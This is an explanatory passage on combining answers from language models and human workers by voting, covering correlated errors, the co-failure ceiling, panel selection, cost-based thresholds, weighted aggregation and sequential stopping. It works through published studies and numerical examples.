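When answers are scored only as right or wrong, the correlation between two workers' scores shows whether they tend to fail on the same tasks. It doesn't show whether they give the same wrong answer, which matters for any task with more than two possible answers.

Kim and colleagues measured this second kind of overlap using published results from two multiple-choice leaderboards. They counted how often two models gave the same answer to questions both got wrong. On Helm, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if models chose among the wrong options at random. On HuggingFace's leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3,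 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting them.

Writers of multiple-choice questions try to make some wrong options tempting, so even two strangers who both answered wrongly would choose the same option more often than the one-third of the time expected from random choice. The high match rates are therefore weak evidence that the models have a common origin. They are still good evidence about how well voting works, because a tempting wrong option collects votes whatever makes it tempting.

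Kim and colleagues also found that when two models were both wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they were more accurate models, even after controlling for shared developers and, where known, shared architecture and similar size. On Helm, an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy was associated with about 5.5 percentage points more agreement when both were wrong, and somewhat more if the other model was also strong. Replacing weak workers with strong ones reduces the number of errors, but the remaining errors are more likely to match. The data came from models available by mid-2025, so they don't show how far the trend has continued since then.

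### Tasks that every worker gets wrong

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) starts from the share of tasks, β, on which all the workers fail. Any rule that picks one of the workers' answers can be right on at most 1 − β of the tasks. Chen calls this limit the *co-failure ceiling*. It applies to a majority vote and to a program that tries to send each question to the most suitable model.

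The pairwise correlations don't determine β once there are three or more workers. Suppose three workers are each wrong half the time, with a correlation of zero between every pair. In one such group, either exactly one worker is wrong or all three are, with each of the four patterns equally likely. All three then fail together 25% of the time, and the majority is wrong 25% of the time. In another group, either nobody is wrong or exactly two workers are, again with four equally likely patterns. All three never fail together, but the majority is wrong 75% of the time. The effective number of votes is three in both groups.

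Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. On 17 of the 330 problems that every model attempted, all 67 were wrong, which gives a β of 5.2% and a ceiling of 94.8%. Because the estimate of β rests on only 17 problems, its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%. A standard statistical model that attributes correlated errors to one shared factor predicted a β of only 2.1%. The best single model scored 83.6%.

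The format of the question had a large effect on how often all the models failed together. On 130 multiple-choice questions from GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, at least one of the 52 models compared got each question right. Chen then removed the answer options from 79 of the test's questions and had five language models grade the free-text replies. On 10 of the 79 (12.7%), every model failed. Guessing probably explains part of the difference, because when dozens of models choose among a few options, at least one is likely to guess right. A low β on a multiple-choice test is therefore weak evidence that the models will rarely all fail on the same invoice, where there is no list of totals to guess from.

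A majority vote can also fall well short of the ceiling. In the earlier example with one misleading task in ten, all five workers are wrong on 3.3% of tasks, so the ceiling is 96.7%, but the majority is right on only 90.5%. As more workers are added, the ceiling approaches 100%, because eventually someone gets even a misleading task right, while the vote's accuracy approaches 90%. To reach the ceiling, the requester would have to know which worker to believe on each task. Chen trained several programs to make that choice for a smaller pool of 15 models, and the best captured only 9% of the possible gain, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

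*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. But the vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

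Manrique and colleagues attribute the vote's poor result to correlated errors. The models' accuracies also ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%, so weak models could outvote strong ones, but this inequality can't explain the result by itself. The average accuracy was about 74.6%, and 15 independent workers with that average would produce a correct majority about 98% of the time, well above the best model's score. Shared errors must have caused most of the gap between that figure and the vote's actual accuracy.

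Some of these errors came from the questions themselves. One of the five questions that every model missed depended on a government resolution that the models had not received. Others were ambiguously worded or rested on a disputed point of doctrine. Adding models would not have supplied the missing document, and where the official answer is open to dispute, the answer the models agreed on may not be wrong.

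The vote still did about ten points better than the average model, so a requester who had to pick one of the 15 without knowing their accuracy would have been better off with the vote. But a requester who has labelled a sample to measure correlation can also use it to estimate each worker's accuracy. The requester can then compare the vote with the best single worker before paying for the other fourteen, preferably on fresh tasks, since the top scorer in a small sample may have been partly lucky.

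## Choosing workers whose errors differ

A requester can try to lower the error correlation by changing who votes. Running the same model again costs the least. Giving the runs different instructions costs a little more, adding other models costs more still, and adding people costs the most. A vote can cancel only errors whose causes the workers don't share, so each option helps only to the extent that it makes those causes differ between workers.

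### The same model, sampled again

A majority vote among repeated runs of one model corrects errors that the model makes in a minority of runs, but not errors it makes in most runs.

In the original tests of self-consistency by Wang and colleagues, larger models tended to gain more. UL2, a small model, solved only 4.1% of GSM8K problems with a single attempt and gained 3.2 percentage points from self-consistency, while the much larger PaLM gained 17.9.

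Recent models make fewer errors on such problems, so voting has less to correct. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on MATH-500. Accuracy was 98% with one attempt, 99.2% with three, and 99.6% with fifteen, at about 15 times the cost. Loo considers this poor value, but three attempts cut the error rate from 2% to 0.8%, which may be worth the cost if errors are expensive. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, gained only 0.4 points on a reading test with 20 attempts. Its accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at about ten attempts and then declined slightly, but with only 250 questions the decline may be chance. In these tests a separate model chose the final answer from the attempts, so they were not strictly majority votes.

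Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, examined why voting helps some models more than others. He used Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without first writing out a chain of reasoning. He ran two sizes of Qwen3 eight times on each of 1,171 problems from five tests and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. For the larger model on MATH-500, they matched 30% of the time without reasoning and 49% with it. The rate was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons. When he counted only problems that both modes had got wrong at least twice, it was still higher in all nine comparisons that had enough data.

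Matching errors are harder to outvote, but reasoning left fewer errors to correct. With reasoning, the share of problems on which fewer than half of the attempts were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6%. Across eight models, going from one attempt to eight on MATH-500 added 1.1 points for those that reasoned and 3.5 points for those that didn't, removing about a quarter of the errors in both groups. A requester using a model without reasoning would therefore do well to turn reasoning on before paying for more votes.

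On hard questions, voting over repeated samples from one model can lower the chance of a right answer more often than it raises it. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond. Voting made a right answer less likely than a single attempt did on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the other. Overall accuracy does not necessarily fall, because the gains can be larger than the losses. For example, a large vote can lower the chance of a right answer from 20% to nearly 0% on a question where a wrong answer is more common, but raise it from 60% to nearly 100% on another question.

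### The same model with different instructions

If random word choice doesn't vary the errors enough, the requester might tell each run to approach the problem differently. This could cancel errors caused by an unsuitable method. It can't supply knowledge the model lacks, and all the runs still read the same scan.

Nitarach tested the idea with his entry in the AI Mathematical Olympiad contest. GPT-OSS-120B attempted each of the 50 problems eight times. The model's standard instructions were to explore, plan and check its work. The three alternatives were to start with small cases, to work backwards from the constraints, and to classify the problem and apply a known technique.

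| Instructions for the eight attempts | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| All standard | 39.3 (average of 21 runs) |
| 5 standard, 1 of each alternative | 40 |
| 3 standard, 2 small cases, 2 backwards, 1 classify | 40 |
| 2 of each | 38 |
| All small cases | 37 |
| All backwards | 39 |
| All classify | 36 |

Nitarach concludes that more variety makes the vote worse, and gives two reasons. The model's attempts already differed because it was running at a high *temperature*, the setting that controls how random its word choice is. The alternative instructions also seemed to make individual attempts less accurate. He then halved the temperature, which should have left more room for varied instructions to help, but the model solved 36 problems with the equal mix and 38 with the standard instructions.

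The experiment gives no evidence that mixing instructions helps, but it is too small to show that mixing does harm. Scores with the standard instructions had a standard deviation of 1.7 problems, and each of the other rows is a single run, so 40, 40 and 38 are all ordinary scores for the unmodified system.

One piece of Nitarach's evidence, the correlation between attempts estimated separately for each problem, does not show whether the errors are related. He finds that this correlation is always negative and infers that there was no correlation left to remove. But his formula always gives −1/(N − 1) for N attempts, unless all are right or all are wrong. With eight attempts, the result is −0.143 whether one of them was right or seven were.

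### Different models

Models from different developers are trained differently, so a vote among them can cancel mistakes that one model makes consistently. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) found that the error correlation, averaged over five tests, was 0.68 between repeated runs of one model, 0.52 between Qwen models of different sizes, and 0.47 between models from different developers. By the formula for the effective number of votes, four workers at these correlations are worth 1.3, 1.6 and 1.7 votes. Using different models instead of repeated runs of one model lowered the correlation on every test. Using different developers as well did not consistently lower it further, since the Qwen models were less correlated than the models from different developers on three of the five tests.

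Liu's main experiment separated choosing an answer from producing one. Qwen3-235B wrote 12 solutions to each problem, and two methods chose among its answers. Self-consistency picked the most common one. The other method used a panel of three models, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5, each of which solved the problem once without seeing Qwen's solutions. It picked the Qwen answer that matched the most panel members, breaking ties by how often Qwen gave each answer.

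| Test | Problems | Self-consistency | Panel's choice | Right answer among the 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME-2024 | 30 | 36.7% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| AIME-2025 | 30 | 33.3% | 40.0% | 43.3% |
| OlympiadBench | 674 | 65.4% | 72.6% | 79.1% |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 95.2% | 96.6% | 98.6% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | 33.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 1,000 | 43.8% | 46.2% | 48.9% |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 96.7% | 97.2% | 97.9% |

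On AIME-2024, a competition mathematics test, the panel found the right answer every time Qwen had produced it. But the 20-point gain amounts to only six problems. The 7.2-point gain on OlympiadBench comes from many more problems and is better evidence that the panel helped.

These results seem to conflict with those of Kohli and of Manrique and colleagues, whose panels mostly did worse than their best member. Lower correlation can't explain the difference, because Liu's average of 0.47 is higher than the correlation on any of Kohli's four datasets.

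Different baselines explain part of this. Kohli and Manrique compared the vote with the best member, whereas Liu compared it with repeated runs of Qwen, a weak member on AIME-2024. DeepSeek's own most common answer was right on 63.3% of those problems, so switching to DeepSeek would have beaten the panel's choice among Qwen's answers. When DeepSeek supplied the 12 solutions, a panel of other models raised its score to 83.3%, but those models may have been stronger than DeepSeek. A direct vote of all four models scored 70%, and removing either Qwen or DeepSeek raised the score to 77%. Liu also compared mixed panels with repeated runs of the same models, averaged so that member accuracy was equal. Mixing added 12.5 to 16.7 points on AIME-2024, but on AIME-2025 and GPQA-Diamond the difference ranged from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 3.6.

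The tasks also differ in how many answers are possible. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so wrong answers can easily differ, while Kohli's and Manrique's models chose from at most four options. Liu's four models never all gave the same wrong answer on the 60 AIME problems, but they did so 14.3% of the time on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question. The error correlations don't capture this difference.

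Some errors remain whichever models are used. On one GPQA-Diamond question about the energy needed to form a compound, all four models answered per mole, as textbooks usually do, but the official answer was per gram. Liu also acknowledges that a vote may not beat the strongest member when the members are very unequal in ability. In a programming test, the panel's choice was right 90.9% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the best single model.

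Using different models can also help with numerical estimates, where the requester takes the median (the middle value) instead of counting votes. In *Wisdom of the Machines*, Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026) had three vision models estimate weights and prices from photographs. In one example, two models' estimates of a person's weight were too low and the third's was too high, and the median was closer than any single model's estimate. Across the tests, combining one answer from each model at low temperature (little randomness) worked best, and sampling at higher temperatures did not help significantly.

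### Picking a panel by accuracy and correlation

If workers' errors were independent, the requester should choose the most accurate workers. Errors usually aren't independent, so a weaker worker can be more useful than a stronger one. Suppose three runs of one model each get 100 out of 1,000 yes-or-no tasks wrong, and at least two runs are wrong on 90 tasks. The majority vote is then wrong on those 90 tasks, an error rate of 9%. Now suppose the requester replaces two of the runs with two other models that each get 130 tasks wrong. If at least two of the three workers are now wrong on only 60 tasks, the vote's error rate falls to 6%.

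Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, turn this trade-off into a selection method for yes-or-no questions.

1. Have every candidate answer a labelled sample, and pick the one whose answers are most informative about the right ones. This is normally the most accurate.
2. For each remaining candidate, estimate how much its answer would reduce the uncertainty about the right answer once the answers of the chosen workers are known.
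3. Add the candidate with the largest reduction, and repeat until the budget is spent.

An exact copy of a chosen worker adds nothing, and neither does a worker that answers at random. If errors are equally likely whether the right answer is yes or no, the value of adding worker j to a chosen group S is

I(Y; X<sub>j</sub>) − I(X<sub>j</sub>; X<sub>S</sub>) + I(E<sub>j</sub>; E<sub>S</sub>)

Here Y is the right answer, X stands for workers' answers and E for their errors, and I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term rewards accuracy, and the second penalises repeating answers the group has already given. The third corrects that penalty, which would otherwise be too severe because accurate workers often agree simply by being right.

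Turkmen and his co-authors tried the method with 12 models on medical exam questions converted to yes-or-no form. They used 80% of the questions to choose the models and 20% to test them. In one run, the method first chose OpenAI's GPT-5-chat and GPT-4.1, then added Qwen3-235B, Kimi-K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, although other OpenAI models were more accurate than some of these. On average, five models chosen this way were wrong 16.3% of the time, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate. Without the third term, the method chose much weaker models, including one with 66% accuracy in second place, and its error levelled off at around 17.3%.

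GPT-5-chat alone was wrong about 16.9% of the time, and adding four models cut that by only about 0.6 percentage points. The test combined the five answers with a program rather than a majority vote. For each pattern of answers, the program chose the answer that had most often been right for that pattern in the first 80% of the items. It could therefore follow one strong model over three weak ones, which a majority vote can't do. With 12 models there are 4,096 possible patterns, too many to estimate well from the sample, and the error rose again.

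A requester who plans to use a majority vote can score each possible panel of workers by the accuracy of its majority answers. Twelve candidates make 220 possible panels of three, and a computer can score all of them from the answers already collected. As with single workers, the requester should score the highest-scoring panel again on fresh tasks.

### Adding people

People cost more than models but may make errors for different reasons. A clerk who can't read a creased invoice can flatten the original or phone the supplier. If the clerk has only the scan the models used, the crease can mislead both the clerk and the models.

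Some evidence suggests that people and models complement each other. Talebirad and colleagues describe a study by Schoenegger and colleagues that compared 12 language models with 925 human forecasters on 31 yes-or-no questions. Averaging the human and machine forecasts worked better than showing the models the median human forecast. However, the study averaged probabilities, which is different from counting votes.

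People hired online may also use a language model to answer, in which case the requester pays for human judgement without getting it. Suppose three people each err 10% of the time on yes-or-no tasks, independently. Each then independently has a probability u of pasting the task into the same chatbot, which also errs 10% of the time and gives everyone the same answer. Their individual accuracy doesn't change, but the correlation between any two people's errors becomes u², the probability that both used the chatbot.

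If at least two people paste the task, the chatbot's answer decides the vote and the error is 10%. Otherwise the three answers are independent and the error is 2.8%. The average error is 4.7% when u is one third and 6.4% when u is one half. Openly replacing one of the three people with the chatbot makes the problem worse, because a single person who pastes the task then gives the chatbot's answer a majority. With u at one third, the average error rises to 6.8%.

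Accuracy checks alone would miss this, because everyone is still right 90% of the time. The requester can include some tasks on which popular chatbots are known to give a particular wrong answer. If workers give that answer much more often than people working without a chatbot do, some of them are probably copying from a chatbot. The same check can reveal whether a person and a model on a mixed panel are separate sources.

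### Testing the panel against one worker

Whatever the mix of workers, the requester can find out whether the vote is better than spending the same money on one of them.

1. Label two separate samples of ordinary tasks.
2. Use one sample to choose the panel and the best single worker that the same budget can buy. If the panel makes three calls to a cheap model, the alternative might be one call to a model that costs three times as much, or a cheaper model given longer to reason.
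3. Run both on the other sample, without changing either.
4. Count the tasks that only the vote got right and the tasks that only the single worker got right.

Comparisons should use equal computing resources, because extra votes can use up resources that would have improved each answer. In Nitarach's contest entry, all attempts had to fit within five hours on one processor. The smaller GPT-OSS-20B solved an average of 31 problems with eight attempts at each, but only 26 in a single run with 32 attempts. With 32 attempts, each had less time, and accuracy per attempt fell from 61% to 52%. The larger GPT-OSS-120B averaged 39.3 problems with eight attempts and the same time limit.

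The two counts in step 4 give more information than the difference in accuracy. To judge methods that replace the majority's answer, *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) similarly counts the errors they correct separately from the right answers they spoil. Two methods with the same net gain can spoil very different numbers of right answers, which matters if some mistakes are more serious than others.

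Suppose that, on 400 fresh invoices, the vote is right and the single worker wrong on 18, and the reverse is true on 8. The vote is then 2.5 percentage points more accurate. If the two were equally accurate, each of these 26 invoices would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time, so the result is only weak evidence for the vote. With 1,600 invoices and the same proportions, the counts would be 72 and 32, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 trials.

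## Comparing answers, setting the threshold and deciding when to stop

### Deciding which answers match

Before counting votes, the requester has to decide which answers count as the same. Suppose five workers read an invoice for 4,810 euros. Three read it correctly and write "4810", "€4,810.00" and "4.810 EUR", while the other two misread it and both write "4310". A program that compares answers character by character finds two votes for 4310 and one for each of the others, so the wrong total wins a plurality vote. A rule that is too loose hides disagreement. If the program treats totals within 500 euros of each other as equal, it counts all five answers as matching.

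For values that workers copy, such as totals and dates, the requester can convert every answer to one standard form before comparing. Calculated values also need a tolerance, such as SETI@home's 0.1 hertz, but two results can then match a third without matching each other. For example, 50.00 and 50.16 hertz both match 50.08, but they differ from each other by 0.16. One solution is to accept the result that matches the most others.

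False disagreement, when correct answers fail to match, costs money even if it doesn't change the outcome. If each computer on BOINC is right 99% of the time, two copies of a job agree about 98% of the time. If rounding stops a tenth of the correct pairs from matching, the server has to send a third copy for about 12% of jobs instead of 2%. *Smart Redundancy for Distributed Computation* (Brun, Edwards and colleagues, 2011) describes BOINC's remedy, *homogeneous redundancy*. The server sorts computers into classes whose members return identical results and sends every copy of a job to the same class, so it can require an exact match. But similar computers may share bugs, so a match between them is weaker evidence that the answer is correct.

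Programs can do the same job with different code, so the requester can run them all on the same inputs and treat those with identical outputs as one answer. This can count different answers as the same if the inputs leave out unusual cases. For example, two sales tax programs might handle refunds differently but match on every test invoice because none had a negative total.

For free text, the requester can ask a language model whether each of two answers implies the other, and group them if so. "The supplier charged 4,810 euros" and "The bill came to €4,810" belong together. "The supplier charged over 4,000 euros" follows from the first sentence but doesn't imply it, so it belongs in another group. The matching model can also make mistakes. The requester can estimate how often by labelling some pairs by hand and counting the model's missed matches and false matches separately.

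Repairing a badly formatted answer so that it can be counted may do more harm than good. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, found that when a model formatted an answer badly, its reasoning had often gone wrong too. When they discarded such answers and asked again instead of repairing them, the first two votes were both wrong on fewer steps.

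### How many votes to require

A majority is the natural threshold when both kinds of error are equally harmful. Suppose three workers check payment requests, half of which are fraudulent. Each worker independently approves a genuine request 90% of the time and a fraudulent one 10% of the time. For 1,000 requests, the three possible rules give these results on average.

| Votes needed to pay | Frauds paid | Genuine requests refused | Cost if each error costs €1 | Cost if paying a fraud costs €20 | Cost if refusing a genuine request costs €20 |
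|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.5 | 135.5 | €136 | €145.50 | €2,710.50 |
| At least two | 14 | 14 | €28 | €294 | €294 |
| At least one | 135.5 | 0.5 | €136 | €2,710.50 | €145.50 |

In the last two columns, the other kind of error still costs €1. Unanimity and majority give different results only when exactly two workers approve. When half of requests are fraudulent, a request with two approvals is nine times as likely to be genuine as fraudulent, so requiring unanimity is cheaper only if paying a fraud costs more than nine times as much as refusing a genuine request. A unanimously approved request is 729 times as likely to be genuine, so if paying a fraud costs more than 729 times as much, the requester should refuse every request. When only 1% of requests are fraudulent, requiring unanimity is cheaper than majority only if paying a fraud costs more than 891 times as much.

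Shared errors can change which rule is best. Suppose that on one request in ten, the workers all rely on the same clue and give the same answer, which is still right 90% of the time. Requiring unanimity then lets through 5.45 frauds per 1,000 requests instead of 0.5. If each fraud costs €100 and each refusal of a genuine request costs €1, a requester who assumes the workers' errors are independent expects unanimity to cost €185.50 per 1,000 requests. It actually costs about €672, which is more than the €500 cost of refusing every request.

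In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) tested how much this matters in practice. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on four tasks with known answers: checking claims against evidence, finding errors in mathematical solutions, reviewing code, and telling true answers from common misconceptions. They used half of the items to choose a threshold for each group of models and the other half to measure the cost of the group's errors. The cost ratio, adjusted for how common bad items were, ranged from one quarter to four.

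On Li and Hai's scale, majority voting had an average cost of 60.25. Choosing thresholds according to the costs, but assuming independent errors, reduced this to 52.50, and taking shared errors into account reduced it to 50.77. The two cost-based methods chose different thresholds in 40.9% of cases, but most of these changes can't have mattered much, since about 82% of the total saving came from considering costs. A requester should therefore work out the costs first, then use the correlations to refine the threshold if it has enough labelled data. Shared errors could matter much more at more extreme cost ratios than Li and Hai tested, as in the €100 example.

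### Returning no answer

Sometimes the requester would rather have no answer than a harmful one. *Consensus sampling*, proposed in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025), combines several models and can return no answer. It uses the probability that each model assigns to a reply instead of counting votes, so the models don't have to produce the same reply. The requester chooses *s*, the number of models it assumes to be safe, and *R*, the maximum number of attempts.

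1. Pick one of the models at random and have it write a reply.
2. Calculate the probability that each model would have written this reply.
3. Average the *s* smallest of these probabilities, and divide the result by the average over all the models.
4. Return the reply with a probability equal to this ratio. Otherwise, start again.
5. After *R* failed attempts, return nothing.

Suppose there are three models and *s* is 2. Two models are safe, and both give the same good reply 60% of the time, while their other replies never match. The third always gives a harmful reply that the other two never give. The two smallest probabilities for the harmful reply are both zero, so the method never returns it. The two smallest for the good reply are 0 and 0.6, so each attempt has a 30% chance of returning it. With five attempts, the method returns nothing 16.8% of the time.

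The guarantee follows from step 4. On any attempt, the probability of returning a particular reply is the average of the *s* smallest probabilities the models give it. That average can't exceed the reply's average probability among the *s* safest models. Over *R* attempts, the risk of a harmful reply is therefore at most *R* times the average risk of the *s* safest models.

This bound is useful only if at least *s* of the models are safe. If two of the three models give the harmful reply, the average risk of the safest two is 50% and the guarantee is worthless. The safe models must also have some replies in common, or the method returns nothing. The requester also needs access to each model's probabilities, which rules out services that provide only text.

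A variant in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) keeps the rejected replies. If every attempt fails, it returns either nothing or one of these replies, with equal probability. This halves the share of unanswered requests, but the bound above no longer applies, because the returned reply has already failed the test and, in the example, could be the harmful one.

### Weighting the votes

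A requester that knows how accurate its workers are can give more weight to the better workers' answers. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate workers' accuracy without knowing any of the right answers.

1. Take the majority's answer to each task as provisionally right.
2. For each worker, calculate how often they gave each possible answer when a particular answer was provisionally right. Also calculate how common each right answer is.
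3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each answer to each task is right.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the probabilities as weights, until the estimates stop changing.

The second step records a full table of errors for each worker because some workers make one kind of error more often than another. For example, a cautious reviewer might reject many genuine payments but almost never approve a fraudulent one.

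In the earlier group, one worker is right 95% of the time and the other two are each right 70% of the time. In a large sample, the first comparison with the majority gives estimated accuracies of 89% for the strong worker and 79% for the others. Based on these estimates, the strong worker has only a 36% chance of being right when both others disagree. As the method is repeated, the estimates approach the true accuracies and this chance rises to 78%. The requester then follows the strong worker and is right 95% of the time, compared with 88.9% under a plain majority vote.

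The method assumes that workers err independently once the right answer is fixed. If the two weaker workers are copies of the same model, they always agree, so their answer is always the majority. The method then estimates that both are always right and that the strong worker is right only 68% of the time. The requester accepts the copies' answers and is right 70% of the time. Repeating the steps doesn't help, because the estimates fit the votes perfectly.

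Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, prove that if errors are independent and a task has K equally likely answers, no method is more accurate than a vote in which a worker with accuracy x has weight

ln((K − 1)x / (1 − x))

They call this *Optimal Weight*. With two possible answers, a worker who is 95% accurate has a weight of 2.94 and one who is 70% accurate has a weight of 0.85, so two of the weaker workers can't outvote the stronger one. With four possible answers, the weights are 4.04 and 1.95, and the stronger worker only narrowly outvotes the two weaker ones. Agreement between two workers is stronger evidence when there were more wrong answers they could have chosen. If all workers are equally accurate, a plain vote is optimal.

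Their second method, *Inverse Surprising Popularity*, doesn't require knowing how accurate each worker is. It uses previous tasks to measure how often workers agree, then compares the votes for each answer with an expected count. To calculate this count, it supposes that each worker had given a different answer and predicts how the others would have voted. It selects the answer whose votes exceed the expected count by the most.

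For example, suppose two workers always answer yes-or-no questions correctly and two answer by tossing a coin. If the two reliable workers say yes and the others say no, an ordinary vote is tied. But the two reliable workers have always agreed in the past, so if either had said no, the other would be expected to say no too. This raises the expected count for "no" to 2.33 and lowers it for "yes" to 1.67. "Yes" wins because it received two votes, more than expected, while "no" also received two, fewer than expected.

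With accuracies estimated from the models' agreement, Optimal Weight beat majority voting among four models by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points on three datasets. Inverse Surprising Popularity beat it by 0.5 to 1.1 points. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Optimal Weight scored 90.37% and majority voting scored 89.32%, but the best single model scored 91.02%.

Ai and colleagues also tested the methods on the MMLU questions where at least two of the four models gave the same wrong answer. Majority voting was right on 17.23% of these, Inverse Surprising Popularity on 18.66% and Optimal Weight on 24.79%. Any vote would do badly on questions chosen this way, and even Optimal Weight made only about 9% fewer errors than majority voting.

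A method can also estimate the errors workers share. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) does this with the *Ising model* from physics, which gives each worker a tendency to say yes and each pair of workers a tendency to vote alike. In the simpler version, the pairs' tendencies don't depend on the right answer, and the result is a weighted vote in which workers who repeat each other count for less. In the full version, the pairs' tendencies do depend on the right answer, so agreement itself can be evidence. If workers all vote the same way on fraudulent invoices but split on genuine ones, their agreement suggests fraud even if they all voted "genuine".

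They tested these methods on the yes-or-no judgements of ten language models, without giving the methods any right answers.

| Task | Plain vote | Weights assuming independence | Simpler Ising model | Full Ising model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer a question? | 80.4% | 82.0% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 69.5% | 69.4% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
| Is a summary accurate? | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.6% | 80.1% |

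Weights that assumed independence barely helped on the first two tasks but helped a lot on the third, where the plain vote was not much better than a coin toss. The full Ising model gained a further 6 to 10 points on each task. These gains are much larger than those in Kohli's tests, where the stable methods recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors, so a requester shouldn't expect them on every task. The full model also needs a lot of data because it estimates two tendencies for each pair of workers, and ten workers make 45 pairs. The tests used 1,000 to 3,000 items. A requester can check on a small labelled sample whether the extra complexity is worthwhile.

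### Stopping when one answer is far enough ahead

Easy tasks often need fewer votes than difficult ones, so the requester can save money by collecting votes one at a time and stopping when one answer leads by k votes. Suppose there are two possible answers and each vote is independently wrong with probability e. By the earlier formula, the chance that a majority is right depends only on the size of its lead, and here voting always stops at a lead of k. The error rate is therefore

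(e/(1 − e))<sup>k</sup> / (1 + (e/(1 − e))<sup>k</sup>)

With e = 0.1 and k = 3, this is (1/729)/(1 + 1/729), or 1/730, which is about 0.14%.

Each vote increases the right answer's lead by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average. When voting stops, the right answer is three ahead in 729 cases out of 730 and three behind in the other, so its average lead is 2.992. Voting therefore takes an average of 2.992/0.8, or 3.74, votes. About 73% of tasks finish after three votes. The following table compares this rule with others when e is 0.1.

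| Rule | Average votes | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Two votes, and a third if they differ | 2.18 | 2.8% |
| Lead of two | 2.44 | 1.2% |
| Lead of three | 3.74 | 0.14% |
| Majority of nine, stopping when five agree | 5.55 | 0.09% |
| Majority of nine, collecting all votes | 9 | 0.09% |

The first row shows BOINC's usual procedure for a question with two possible answers. Requiring a lead of two would cut its error by more than half but take about 12% more work. BOINC also has an option that uses less computing, *adaptive replication*, which accepts results from trusted computers without sending out a second copy of the task. It doesn't correct accidental errors by those computers.

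Stopping a majority vote of nine once five workers agree never changes the result, because the remaining four can't overturn it. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026) used this rule with nine models in *EMS*, starting with those that had agreed most often with past majorities. It needed 32% fewer models on average over six tests. The most it could save is 44%, since at least five must answer.

Brun and colleagues studied the rule of stopping once one answer leads by k votes, which they call *iterative redundancy*. With workers who are right 70% of the time, reaching about 97% reliability takes 19 votes if the requester always collects the full set, an average of 14.2 if it stops once ten agree, and an average of 9.4 if it stops at a lead of four. They also tested the rule with BOINC software on 200 machines programmed to return wrong results 30% of the time. Unplanned failures lowered the machines'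 reliability to between 64% and 67%, but iterative redundancy still achieved the highest reliability for the number of votes used.

The requester can apply the rule without knowing e, but needs it to predict the error rate. Waiting for each round of answers takes time. In simulations by Brun and colleagues, results took 1.4 to 2.8 times as long as when the server requested all the votes at once.

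When a question has many possible answers, the requester can't tell in advance how many will appear. In *Best-of-∞*, Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2026) estimate after each vote how likely it is that the leading answer is the model's most common one, allowing for answers that haven't appeared yet, and stop when the evidence is strong enough. With GPT-OSS-20B on a set of competition mathematics problems, this method needed an average of three attempts to match the accuracy of a fixed ten, and about ten to match a fixed hundred. The model's most common answer can still be wrong.

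The same is true of waiting for a lead. On a misleading task where each worker is wrong 80% of the time, waiting for a lead of three gives the wrong answer 98.5% of the time, after an average of 4.8 votes. Tasks where workers are evenly divided take nine votes on average. A requester can therefore limit the number of votes and pass unresolved tasks to a person, but this won't catch most of the misleading ones.

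### A million steps in a row

Small error rates matter most when a task has many steps and one mistake ruins the result. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three votes in MAKER, a system that solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2<sup>20</sup> − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

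For each move, MAKER gave GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, the strategy, the position of the disks and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the resulting position. The system discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted and collected votes until one answer was three votes ahead. It made all the moves without an error.

If each vote is independently wrong once in 1,000 times, a model working alone has essentially no chance of completing the puzzle. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes on every move raises the chance of a perfect run to about 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only slightly more votes per step.

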